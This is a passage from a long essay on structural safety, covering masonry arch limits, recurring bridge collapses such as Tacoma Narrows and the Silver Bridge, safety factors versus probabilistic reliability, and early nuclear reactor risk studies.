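A designer could start from the limit arch and thicken it until the stress is acceptable. Huerta assumes a medium sandstone that weighs 20 kilonewtons per cubic metre and crushes at 20 MPa, and divides the crushing stress by five to get an allowable stress of 4 MPa. Half the arch weighs about 283 kilonewtons per metre of breadth. At 4 MPa, a strip of stone only 7 centimetres wide can carry that weight, and Huerta calculates that the arch needs about 8 centimetres of extra thickness.

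The resulting arch is 1.08 metres thick and has a factor of safety of five against crushing, so a designer who trusted the stress calculation would consider it safe. But it is only 8 percent thicker than an arch on the point of collapse, so a small error in its shape could bring it down.

The alternative is to multiply the limit thickness by a *geometrical factor of safety*, usually 2 for arches, which gives a thickness of 2 metres. The line of thrust then has plenty of room, and a mason can tell by looking that the arch is thick enough.

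Huerta also calculates how far this proportional rule can go before crushing becomes the danger. Let the span be s, the thickness t, the weight of the stone per unit of volume γ and the allowable stress σ. Half of a semicircle has length πs/4, so for each metre of breadth half the arch weighs γtπs/4. With a geometrical factor of 2, the line of thrust can reach the base at a quarter of the thickness from the outer edge. If the stress spreads evenly around that line, it acts on a strip of width t/2. The stress is therefore

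(γtπs/4) ÷ (t/2) = πγs/2

The thickness cancels, and the stress grows in direct proportion to the span, as the square-cube law requires. Setting it equal to σ gives the largest span:

s = 2σ/πγ

For this sandstone the answer is about 127 metres, which Huerta gives as 128. The table applies the same formula to other spans.

| Span of semicircular arch | Thickness with a geometrical factor of 2 | Stress at the base | Share of crushing strength |
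|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m | 2 m | 0.6 MPa | 3% |
| 72 m | 8 m | 2.3 MPa | 11% |
| 127 m | 14 m | 4 MPa | 20% |
| 637 m | 71 m | 20 MPa | 100% |

The second row has the span of the bridge at Trezzo in Italy, built in the 1370s and destroyed by soldiers in 1416. Nobody built a longer masonry arch until after 1900. So Galileo's limit was real, but for this form and this stone it lay well beyond anything medieval builders attempted. Stresses in churches were lower still. The main piers of St Peter's carry a mean stress of 1.7 MPa, and Heyman estimates that flying buttresses and vaults typically carry stresses of about a hundredth of their stone's strength.

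The formula covers only semicircular arches that carry their own weight. Huerta lists a mean stress of 6.9 MPa in the 90-metre bridge at Plauen in Germany, more than twice what the formula would give for this sandstone. In arches of other forms, strength can matter at shorter spans, so a designer has to check it.

### When the wrong theory gives dangerous advice

Galileo mistakenly applied a law about strength to structures whose problem was stability. The error did little harm to the old churches, because their builders did not know of his law, but it can do harm during repairs. An engineer who thinks in terms of stress will assume that taking weight off a building makes it safer. In the cathedral of Palma de Mallorca, the builders put stone pyramids and heavy walls on top of the vaults, out of sight from below. The extra weight keeps the thrust nearly vertical down the unusually slender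 columns. Removing it would lower the stress but could bring down the building. A small tower on the medieval Devil's Bridge at Martorell, near Barcelona, holds its thin arch in shape in the same way, so taking the tower down for restoration could be dangerous.

Some builders had also refined their rules in ways that contradicted Galileo's square-cube law. *The medieval 'scientia' of structures* examines the rules of the Spanish master Rodrigo Gil de Hontañón, whose buttresses become more slender relative to the span as the building gets larger, whereas the law would make them thicker. Rodrigo Gil found his rule by experience, and the modern analysis confirms that it gives correct dimensions for the thin, dome-like vaults he built.

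The masons still didn't know why their rules worked, so they couldn't calculate where the rules would fail. They were lucky that the limit was so far off. Builders of iron and steel bridges had theories of strength and much stronger materials, but they built closer to limits of a different kind.

### Five collapses, about thirty years apart

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of structural accidents. According to Sean Brady, a forensic engineer, they examined 143 accidents and found that in some of the most prominent bridge failures, the profession had used that type of bridge successfully for years before one collapsed. The table below draws on Brady's summary and on a 2004 article in American Scientist by Henry Petroski, a civil engineer who popularised the study.

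| Year | Bridge | Type | Main cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Girders buckled sideways and twisted |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Iron truss | Too little allowance for wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Steel cantilever | Compressed members buckled |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Wind set the deck oscillating |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Imperfect, welded plates buckled |

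Sibly and Walker concluded that the designers had made the bridges as strong as accepted methods required. The bridges fell because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". A factor that hardly mattered in early, small bridges of the type had become decisive as engineers built larger ones.

Because of buckling, a rule that works for short steel struts can fail for longer ones. A short strut fails when the load crushes it, but a long one bends sideways first. In the simplest case, the buckling load is proportional to 1/L², where L is the strut's length, while the crushing load doesn't depend on length. Suppose a strut would crush at 100 tonnes and buckle at 400. An engineer who considers only crushing correctly predicts that it will fail at 100. With the same cross-section, a strut twice as long buckles at 100 tonnes, and one three times as long buckles at about 44. The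 engineer's formula still gives 100 for the longest strut, and experience with the short ones would not have revealed the error.

The Dee Bridge had the clearest warning. Foundries seldom cast iron beams longer than about 30 feet, so for longer spans builders joined beams end to end and added wrought-iron ties as a precaution. The Dee spans, at almost 100 feet, were the longest of this type. The government inspector disliked the design but passed it in 1846. The historian James Sutherland, whom Petroski quotes, says the inspector virtually admitted that he passed it because so many apparently successful bridges of this type already existed. But the ties compressed and bent the beams, which made them more likely to buckle.

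The intervals between the collapses are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. Sibly and Walker suggested that this is about the time one generation of engineers takes to replace another. The engineers who develop a method know what it leaves out, but their successors learn the method without those reservations, and after enough successes somebody extends it too far. Sibly and Walker offered the regular spacing only as "a point for discussion", and the evidence for it is very thin.

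Five dates picked from a list of 143 accidents can easily look regular. Even if the accidents had been spread over a century and a half, they would have averaged almost one a year, and somebody could have found a series with nearly any interval. The pattern also leaves out failures that don't fit it, including the Niagara-Clifton suspension bridge, which wind destroyed in 1889, and the Silver Bridge, which killed 46 people when it fell in 1967.

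Size hardly explains the collapse of the Tay Bridge. It was the longest bridge in the world in total length, but Petroski notes that none of its spans exceeded what engineers had already built. Its designer had assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what the bridge may have met on the night it fell. A later study of photographs also found broken lugs that pointed to metal fatigue and poor construction. According to *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012), Sibly described the climate before each failure as one of growing span, slenderness or confidence in analysis, or of falling factors of safety. Because any one of these conditions is enough, the description would fit most periods of ambitious building, including those that ended without a collapse.

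Petroski's forecast that a major bridge would fail around 2000 was a better test. In the early 1990s he thought the likeliest type was the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables attached to towers. None collapsed after completion. He then proposed that two footbridges had fulfilled the forecast. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999 because it swayed, and the Millennium Bridge in London closed for the same reason three days after it opened in 2000. When a road bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, he told Discover, in *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, that 2007 "might still be in the range". He later excluded Minneapolis because the bridge's undersized connecting plates were an ordinary design error. Under the forecast, the next failure is due around 2030. The forecast is hard to refute if a swaying footbridge counts as a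 failure and the date can be off by seven years.

The footbridges do support the part of the theory that doesn't depend on dates. Engineers tested the Solferino before it opened with 150 people dancing to a beat. But neither bridge's design allowed for the small sideways push of ordinary walking, which started a slight sway on a long, light bridge. People then fell into step with the sway to keep their balance, which made it worse. Experience with shorter, stiffer footbridges had given engineers no reason to calculate this effect.

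Even so, a few selected failures can't show how often extending a design ends badly without a count of the extended designs that stood. *Analysis of Structural Failures* (Blockley, 1977), published the same year, examined 23 major accidents and found that human error of one kind or another was the main cause. The two findings are compatible, since forgetting the limits of a method is a human error, but Blockley's category also covers carelessness with a method that the engineer fully understood.

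### How a better theory removed the stiffening

The suspension bridge is the most instructive of the five types because its engineers had once known about the danger. In the 19th century, wind damaged or destroyed several bridges with light, flexible decks. John Roebling reviewed these failures before designing his own bridges, and stiffened their decks with deep trusses and diagonal cables. The Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 has both. *Theory and History of Suspension Bridge Design from 1823 to 1940* (1993) gives experience of bridges moving in the wind as a primary reason engineers adopted the stiffening truss.

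They then developed theories to calculate how strong the truss should be, but these theories dealt mainly with traffic. When a train stands on part of a suspension bridge, the deck bends under it and the truss spreads the load. The earlier *elastic theory* treated the cable as if it kept its shape. Josef Melan's *deflection theory* allowed for the cable moving as well. In simplified form, the bending moment in the truss is

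M = M₀ − hy − (H + h)v

M₀ is the moment the traffic would cause in an ordinary beam. H is the horizontal pull in the cable from the bridge's weight, and h is the extra pull from the traffic. The cable sags by y before the traffic arrives, and the traffic pushes it down by a further v. The last term, which elastic theory leaves out, describes how a cable under tension resists a change of shape. On a long, heavy bridge H is very large, so the cable provides most of this resistance and the truss can be much shallower.

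This was correct, and it saved a great deal of steel. The Williamsburg Bridge in New York, designed with elastic theory and opened in 1903, has trusses 40 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff applied deflection theory to the Manhattan Bridge, opened in 1909, whose trusses are 25 feet deep. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with practically no stiffening truss.

The state engineer Clark Eldridge designed a bridge with a 25-foot truss for the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State. Federal officials considered its estimated cost of $11 million too high. STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022) describes how Moisseiff cut the cost to $6.4 million by replacing the truss with solid steel girders 8 feet deep and increasing the main span to 2,800 feet. The span was 350 times the depth of the girders and 72 times the distance between the cables. STRUCTURE magazine (2018) gives ratios of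 168 and 47 for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Three engineers reviewed the design in 1938. They had no time to check the stresses and relied on Moisseiff's reputation. They acknowledged that such a narrow bridge had no precedent, but wrote that this "should give no concern", because deflection theory had shown that width mattered only for how far a steady wind would push the deck sideways. They even thought the span could be longer. Another reviewer, who admitted he wasn't qualified to check the calculations, recommended making the bridge wider.

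The reviewers' best precedent was the George Washington Bridge, which had no stiffening truss and gave no trouble. But its deck was more than five times as heavy as Tacoma's, at about 31,590 pounds per foot compared with 5,700, according to Invention & Technology's *A Bridge That Didn’t Collapse*. That weight damped any motion in the wind. The reviewers also modeled the wind as a steady sideways push.

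The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* reports that leading designers of the 1930s attributed the old collapses to heavy traffic and poor workmanship, so Moisseiff and the reviewers were not ignoring a warning that everybody remembered. Designers thought the stiffening truss was there to control movement due to traffic and temperature. Once they had a better theory of that movement, the deep truss seemed wasteful. The engineers who dropped Roebling's rule had calculated only one of the two dangers it had protected bridges against.

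### Why Tacoma Narrows fell

The deck moved in the wind even during construction, and after the bridge opened in July 1940, motorists came to feel it rise and fall. Eldridge told a newspaper that the movement had no effect on the bridge's safety. Months of movement seemed to support this, and the later investigation found no evidence that the vertical motion had damaged the structure. Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, was testing a model and had recommended covering the flat sides of the girders to deflect the wind. The state had already ordered the steel for this when the bridge fell.

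On the morning of 7 November the wind was about 40 miles an hour and the deck was rippling up and down, as it had before. Shortly after ten it began to twist instead, one side of the road rising as the other fell, up to 45 degrees each way. About an hour later the main span broke up. The only death was a dog in an abandoned car. The Daily Journal of Commerce's *Narrows Bridge is awesome, both times around* (1999) reports that engineers had built the bridge to withstand a wind pressure of 50 pounds per square foot, and that it fell at about 5. Its factor of safety against a steady wind was therefore around ten.

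Physics textbooks later presented the collapse as an example of resonance. In *forced resonance*, an outside force pushes at regular intervals that match the structure's own rhythm, as when an adult pushes a child on a swing. Wind can supply regular pushes because air flowing past an obstacle sheds vortices (whirlpools) on alternate sides. But Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, point out that in a 42-mile-an-hour wind the bridge would have shed about one vortex a second, far too fast to match its twisting, which repeated only once every five seconds. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, trace the resonance story to a newspaper article published two days after the collapse. They also found that video copies of the film of the collapse run 50 percent too fast, so anyone who times the bridge's motion from them gets the wrong rhythm.

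Most engineers now attribute the twisting to *flutter*, a type of *self-oscillation*. Jenkins (2011), in *Self-oscillation*, defines self-oscillation as a regular motion driven by a power source that has no corresponding rhythm. A violinist draws the bow steadily, and the string's vibration determines when it takes energy from the bow. At Tacoma the wind was roughly steady, and the deck's twisting determined when the air pushed it.

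Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this with a short equation. If θ is the angle of twist, then

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here b measures the friction in the structure, which takes energy out of the motion. The energy that the wind adds is measured by a, which grows with wind speed, and ω sets the frequency of the oscillation. The peaks of the oscillation change in proportion to e^((a−b)t/2), so the twisting dies away if a is smaller than b and grows if a is larger.

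For example, suppose b is 0.02 per second. In a wind that makes a equal to 0.01, any twist halves about every 140 seconds. In a stronger wind that makes a equal to 0.03, it doubles every 140 seconds until something breaks or some other effect limits it. An observer in the lighter wind sees the bridge settle every time and can't tell how close the wind is to the strength at which twists start to grow. A stronger wind makes flutter worse, whereas it could reduce resonance by moving the pushes away from the bridge's rhythm.

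Green and Unruh describe a physical model by the engineer Allan Larsen that explains where the energy comes from. As the twisting deck passes through the level position, a vortex forms at its windward edge. The low pressure inside the vortex pulls on the deck as the vortex drifts across at about a quarter of the wind speed. On balance, the vortex adds energy to the motion if it crosses in less time than one full twist, and slows the motion if it takes longer. The threshold is therefore the wind speed at which a vortex crosses in exactly one twist. For a deck 39 feet wide that twists every five seconds, this is about 20 miles an hour, half the speed of the wind that morning.

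The bridge had been through such winds before without twisting. The federal investigators thought it reasonably certain that a metal band holding the deck to the north cable at midspan slipped that morning, and that the slip probably started the twisting. Larsen's simulations also showed that sides with openings, which stop the vortices from forming, raise the threshold several-fold.

The explanation is incomplete. Green and Unruh found that Larsen's model doesn't match the damping measured in wind tunnels at high speeds. Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, argue that no explanation based on airflow has won general acceptance. They propose that the structure itself can pass suddenly from vertical motion to twisting. But under each of the competing accounts, the bridge was too long, narrow, shallow and light, and engineers could act on that in 1941.

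### What the investigators recommended

*The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the report by the three federal investigators, was finished within five months of the collapse. STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints its conclusions. The bridge had been strong enough for every static force that designers usually considered, but tests for static forces don't necessarily cover moving ones. The investigators wanted more research on wind, but wrote that engineers already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, and that the research would make such bridges cheaper.

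That claim matters for cli's proposal that safety engineering has to wait for theory. Engineers who couldn't calculate flutter could still avoid it by making the deck deep, heavy and open to the wind, as Roebling's generation had done. The replacement bridge, opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 feet deep and gratings in the road that let air through. WSDOT also cites engineers who have studied Eldridge's original design and believe it would have survived the storm. Following the old rule would have cost several million dollars more, but it would probably have worked. Anyone who wanted to build a slender bridge safely needed theory.

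Othmar Ammann, an investigator who had designed the George Washington Bridge, was more pessimistic. He wrote that structures of a new magnitude raise problems for which "neither theory nor practical experience furnish an adequate guide", and that engineers had to accept occasional failures in order to make progress. Wind-tunnel testing has since made such failures less likely. The United States requires a wind-tunnel study of a model before anyone builds a bridge with federal money. Engineers kept using deflection theory to calculate the effects of traffic, and added an analysis of the wind.

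Model tests can still surprise engineers. *Flutter stability of twin-box bridge decks* (2024) reports that during tests for the 1915 Çanakkale Bridge in Turkey, the wind speed at which flutter began rose significantly when the windward edge of the deck section could tilt upwards. The engineers discovered this welcome effect by experiment and only then proposed a simple analysis to explain it.

### The Silver Bridge and an unknown way to fail

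The designers of the Silver Bridge, which opened across the Ohio River in 1928, had no literature on the kind of crack that later destroyed it, whereas engineers in 1938 could have read about the effects of wind on bridges.

The original plan for the Silver Bridge used wire cables, but the builder offered a cheaper design that hung the deck from chains of steel bars. The bars were up to 55 feet long, and thick pins joined them through a hole, or "eye", at each end. Older chain bridges had many bars side by side in every link. Griggs (2022), in *Silver Bridge Failure 1967 (aka Point Pleasant Bridge)*, notes that the links of three bridges in Pittsburgh alternated between eight and nine bars. The Silver Bridge used a new heat-treated steel that was strong enough for each link to have only two bars.

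On 15 December 1967, during the evening rush hour, one bar snapped at the eye. The other bar in the pair slid off the pin, and within about a minute the whole suspended bridge had fallen into the river or onto the bank, killing 46 people. Bennett and Mindlin (1973), in *Metallurgical Aspects of the Failure of the Point Pleasant Bridge*, found that a crack had grown to a depth of an eighth of an inch over 40 years. That was enough to break the bar because the steel was strong but not tough, meaning it couldn't stop a crack from spreading.

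NTSB's *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*, a summary by the federal agency that investigated, attributes the crack to stress corrosion and corrosion fatigue, in which rust and load act together. In 1927 nobody knew that these could happen in this kind of steel in ordinary rural air. The designers' stress calculation may have been sound for the failure modes it covered, but it didn't cover these. Experience didn't help either, because the bridge carried traffic for 39 years while the crack grew.

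Inspection had the same gap. In 1903, a panel of engineers had preferred chains to cables partly because inspectors could reach every part of a chain. But this crack was on the inside of the eye, against the pin, and inspectors could have found it only by taking the joint apart, which would have meant dismantling a bridge in use. According to the West Virginia Department of Transportation's *Silver Bridge*, a state maintenance engineer visited nine days before the collapse.

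More bars per link might have saved the bridge even though nobody understood the danger. The steel had a maximum working stress of 50,000 pounds per square inch and began to deform permanently at 75,000. If one of two equally loaded bars breaks at the maximum working stress, the stress in the other rises to 100,000, assuming it stays on its pin. If one of eight breaks, the stress in the remaining seven rises to about 57,000, and they can hold until somebody notices. Engineers had used many bars because older steel was weaker, but the extra bars also protected against a single break, whatever its cause. The bridge's designers gave up that protection when stronger steel made the extra bars look unnecessary.

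After the Silver Bridge collapse, Congress ordered national standards for bridge inspection, which from 1971 required regular checks, typically every two years. The first training manual relied mainly on visual inspection, according to Joseph Krajewski's 2006 thesis, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1967 — Dec 15, Silver Bridge Collapse*. Such inspections have since found many weak bridges, but they would not have found the crack that caused the collapse. The investigators had asked for research into which steels allow cracks to grow slowly, how large a crack each can tolerate under load, and how to detect one in a standing bridge.

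The Silver Bridge had a twin upstream at St. Marys, built in the same year from the same drawings. The twin had never failed, and its record gave no reason to think it had become less safe. Officials still closed it straight after the Silver Bridge collapsed, and later demolished it, because engineers could not show that its bars were free of the same kind of crack.

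## Safety factors and calculated chances of failure

The Silver Bridge and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge each had a factor of safety above one, but against a different failure from the one that destroyed the bridge. Since the 1960s, many engineers have tried to explain or replace such factors by calculating the probability of failure.

### What a factor of safety covers

Keeping the stress in a steel beam below 60 percent of the stress at which the steel yields gives a factor of safety of 5/3. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a retrospective by the structural engineer Bruce Ellingwood, describes that figure as a value judgement that code writers based on past experience, without knowing how likely such a beam was to fail.

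The British factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0 in the early 20th century, according to Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*. In 1939 the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension, because of the wartime shortage of steel. After the war, engineers considered the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both. A factor of safety of this kind is a heuristic safety practice, and the single number has to cover several kinds of trouble:

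- Loads vary, and a roof may have to carry more snow than the designer expected.
- Materials vary, and one batch of concrete may be weaker than the samples.
- Models are imperfect. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, notes that engineers can rarely predict how a structure will respond to a load with high accuracy, even when they know the load and the material exactly.
- People make mistakes, such as misreading a drawing or leaving out a bar.
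- The structure may fail in a way that nobody considered.

Nobody decides how much of the margin covers each source of uncertainty, so if a mill starts to make more uniform steel, code writers can't tell from the factor how far they could safely lower it.

A single safety factor can also mislead when two loads oppose each other. Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell gave an example in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion*, a 1980 report for the National Bureau of Standards. The weight of a structure presses on its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch (psi). The design wind pulls upwards on the windward side with a stress of 500 psi, which leaves a net pull of 100 psi. The material can resist a pull of 200 psi, so the factor of safety appears to be two. But if the wind load rises by only 20 percent, its pull reaches 600 psi and the net pull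 reaches 200 psi, the material's limit, so the factor of safety against wind is just 1.2. Engineers have blamed this effect for the collapse of cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England.

### The reliability index

Reliability theory treats strength and load as quantities that vary. Call the strength R and the load S, and suppose that they are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The structure fails if the margin R − S is negative. The margin is also normally distributed. Its mean is the mean of R minus the mean of S, and its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is the sum of the two variances. The *reliability index* β is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero:

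β = (mean R − mean S) / √(var R + var S)

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean. The table compares two designs.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strength | 200 | 200 |
| Mean load | 100 | 100 |
| Factor of safety | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of strength | 20 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of load | 15 | 30 |
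| Standard deviation of margin | 25 | 50 |
| β | 4 | 2 |
| Probability of failure | about 3 in 100,000 | about 2 in 100 |

Both designs have the same factor of safety, but design B is about 700 times as likely to fail. To raise its β to 4 without reducing the scatter, an engineer would have to raise its mean strength to 300, a safety factor of three.

The calculated probability of failure depends heavily on the shape of the curves far from the average, where engineers have the least data. If the load in design A keeps the same mean and standard deviation but follows a Gumbel distribution, the probability of failure rises from about 3 in 100,000 to about 50 in 100,000. Engineers often use this distribution for the highest load in a period, and it makes extreme values more common. An engineer would need a very long series of measurements to tell which curve was right.

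The meaning of the probability is also open to question. A finished beam has one strength, even if nobody knows it. If an engineer tests the beam and finds it stronger than average, the calculated probability of failure falls, although the beam has not changed. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, says that structural engineers generally treat these probabilities as degrees of belief for this reason, and because they seldom have enough data to treat them as frequencies.

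### Setting new codes by old practice

The 1980 team wanted one set of load rules for buildings of steel, concrete, timber and masonry. They based their decision about how safe a building should be on buildings that engineers already accepted, a procedure called *calibration*. They calculated β for many beams, columns and other members that satisfied the codes of the day, chose typical values, and worked backwards to rules that would give new designs about the same reliability.

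Average practice corresponded to a β of about 3.0 for a building's own weight combined with the weight of occupants or snow, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes. Under the normal distribution, those values mean failure probabilities of about 1 in 740, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25.

"Failure" here means that one member reaches a limit in a simplified calculation. The real building may have reserves that the calculation leaves out, so these numbers are not forecasts of collapse. The National Bureau of Standards report accordingly treats β as a measure of relative reliability, for comparing one design with another. Thoft-Christensen reports that structural failures in Britain killed an average of 14 people a year in the early 1970s, about half of them during construction.

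Errors in a model matter less when engineers compare designs than when they forecast failures. Suppose a model makes every beam look ten times as likely to fail as it really is. If engineers use it to design new beams with the same calculated chance of failure as the old ones, the error largely cancels, and the new beams are about as safe as the old. But the error cancels only if the new designs are similar enough to the old ones that the model is wrong about both in the same way.

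Designers who use the resulting code multiply each load by its own factor, reduce the calculated strength by another, and check that the strength is sufficient, without ever calculating a probability. The proposed load for weight D and occupants L was 1.2D + 1.6L. Weight has the smaller factor because engineers can predict it better. Where wind W opposes weight, the rule was 0.9D − 1.3W, which assumes that the building is slightly light and the wind is strong. In the earlier example, 0.9 × 400 is 360 psi and 1.3 × 500 is 650 psi, so the net pull is 290 psi. The material can resist only 200 psi, so the design fails the check, although it had appeared to have a factor of safety of two.

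Theory produced this improvement, but it did not determine the general level of safety. When the team found that buildings appeared less reliable in wind and earthquakes than under ordinary loads, they kept the lower values. They listed four possible responses for the profession: show that the wind and earthquake calculations were more cautious than they looked, show that the safety margins for ordinary loads were needlessly high, explain why the difference was appropriate, or raise the wind and earthquake loads. They saw arguments for and against each, and left the choice to "a profession-wide debate".

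The American load standard adopted the rules in 1982, and code writers in Canada, Australia, Japan and Europe later took a similar approach. Ellingwood argues in his retrospective that judgement works well while a technology is stable or changes slowly, but that trial and error is no longer an acceptable way to set safety factors when methods change fast and the public expects more. His description of the problem is convincing, but calibration only partly solves it, because its target comes from the designs that trial and error produced. If the old codes were too lax about earthquakes, codes calibrated to them are too lax as well. For an entirely new kind of structure, there may be no accepted practice to calibrate against.

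Europe's codes set a target β of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary structures, 4.3 where failure would have severe consequences, and 3.3 where the consequences would be smaller. Vrouwenvelder complains that these targets don't account for the cost of making a structure safer, although in theory they should, and that it is unclear whether they are based on economics or human safety. Teichgräber adds that structures designed to the codes meet the target only on average, so some are safer than it and others less safe.

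Teichgräber also worries about *hidden safety*, the extra margin in a code's simplified models. For example, a standard traffic model may assume heavier traffic than most bridges carry. An engineer who replaces it with a more accurate model can use less steel and still apply every factor in the code, but the bridge loses a margin that nobody had written down. The designers of Tacoma Narrows gave up a protection against wind in a similar way. Teichgräber proposes adjusting the safety factors whenever a more accurate model replaces a cautious one.

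### Should probability replace the factor?

Alfred Freudenthal, a founder of reliability theory, wanted to go further than calibrated factors. In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, he pointed out that the ratio of strength to load has a statistical distribution, because both quantities vary. A single value of that ratio has little engineering meaning, as designs A and B show. He concluded that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety and should replace the conventional factor.

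The case for calculating the probability of failure is strong. Anyone who chooses a safety factor of 1.7 over 2.0 is already judging how likely failure is, and a stated probability lets other people check that judgement. It also lets an engineer compare safety with cost. Suppose a failure would cost $50 million, and $10,000 of extra steel would reduce its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected saving is $45,000, so the steel is worth buying. If another $10,000 would reduce the probability to 1 in 100,000, the expected saving is only $4,500. On cost alone, the second purchase is not worth making, though the engineer may still owe it to the people inside the structure. The safety factor would rise with both purchases, but it would not show that the second saves less than it costs.

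Designing for the worst case is no substitute for calculating the chance of failure. Thoft-Christensen imagines a column that supports several floors, each fully loaded 1 percent of the time, with loads that change independently every hour. With six floors, the chance that all of them are ever fully loaded at once in 50 years is less than one in a million. A column strong enough to carry all six full loads would waste material, though he warns that loads on real floors may not be independent.

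Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argued that engineers need both methods. Their argument has four steps:

1. Probabilistic risk assessment is particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure would help.
2. In most applications, however, too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure or an objective value for the damage.
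3. Some dangers can't be given a meaningful probability at all.
4. Engineers still have to protect people against those dangers, and safety factors are indispensable for this.

A supporter of full probabilistic design can reject the second step as irrelevant, because decisions require degrees of belief, and an engineer can have those without objective frequencies. The same reply applies to the third step, because an engineer can also assign a degree of belief to the possibility that the analysis has missed something.

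Suppose the engineer of design A does this and puts the chance of some unknown failure at 1 in 1,000. The total probability of failure is then about 1.03 in 1,000, almost all of it from the guess, and raising β from 4 to 5 would barely change the total. The guess also doesn't help the engineer choose between thicker steel, a second set of supports and more frequent inspections. An engineer can therefore put a number on an unknown danger, but the number is little help in choosing a protection, and on that reading the third step still holds.

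The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because extra strength helps against unknown dangers that act like a heavier load or a weaker material, but it did not stop the twisting at Tacoma Narrows. Other unknown dangers need other kinds of margin. For example, extra thickness in a stone arch protects its shape, and extra bars in a chain protect against the loss of one. Vrouwenvelder describes a general version called *robustness*, in which local damage from any cause should not spread until the whole structure collapses.

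Human error needs different treatment. In a comment on the European codes, Thorburn and MacArthur argued that too much emphasis on partial safety factors hides the real risk, which is a gross error in design or construction. If a builder leaves out a support, the lost strength is far more than a safety factor of 1.6 can replace. Checking the drawings and inspecting the site protect better against such errors. Thoft-Christensen also warns that more scientific codes tend to be longer and harder to use, which makes major errors more likely.

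Calculation can also show that an established rule is too weak. In *Holistic approach in engineering design*, Björnsson (2015) used Swedish traffic measurements and accident statistics to simulate heavy lorries leaving the road and hitting bridge supports. He found the European code's simplified treatment of such collisions unsatisfactory. A concrete column designed for the traditional impact loads was not safe enough. Few engineers see enough of these collisions to learn this from experience.

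### Reactors and the first risk calculations

Engineers could calibrate their calculations for buildings against many structures that had stood for decades. The designers of early nuclear reactors had no such record, and a single accident could be a disaster. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 estimate that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability of that accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew or would ever know the exact figure.

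Regulators relied instead on *defence in depth*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC, defines this in *Defense in depth* as multiple independent and redundant layers of protection, so that safety never depends on one layer alone. A reactor might have a system to shut it down, another to cool the fuel in an emergency, and a containment building to hold any radioactive material that escaped. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) traces the idea to First World War trenches and its use in nuclear safety to the 1950s.

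Two early estimates of the risk of a major reactor accident differed by a factor of at least 200,000, and the AEC published neither. In the mid-1960s, one AEC contractor estimated that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. The other estimate put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year.

Experts similarly disagreed about how often a reactor would fail to shut down when needed. General Electric, which built reactors, put the probability at less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff put it at one in 1,000. Multiplying probabilities can easily produce very small numbers. Suppose a reactor has five shutdown devices, any one of which is enough, and each fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in a quadrillion attempts. But if a fire or a manufacturing defect disables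 all five once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that they fail together is about one in 10,000, and adding a sixth device of the same kind won't reduce it. Engineers call failures with a shared cause like this *common-cause failures*. A defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a much larger calculation. It involved nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars, and the NRC published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*.

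The method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, uses two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the combinations of broken valves, dead batteries and human mistakes that could cause it. For example, if an event tree starts with a pipe that breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails in one of every 100 such breaks, and the containment then fails in one of every ten of those cases, that sequence happens once in a million years. Analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences they have found to get the total risk.

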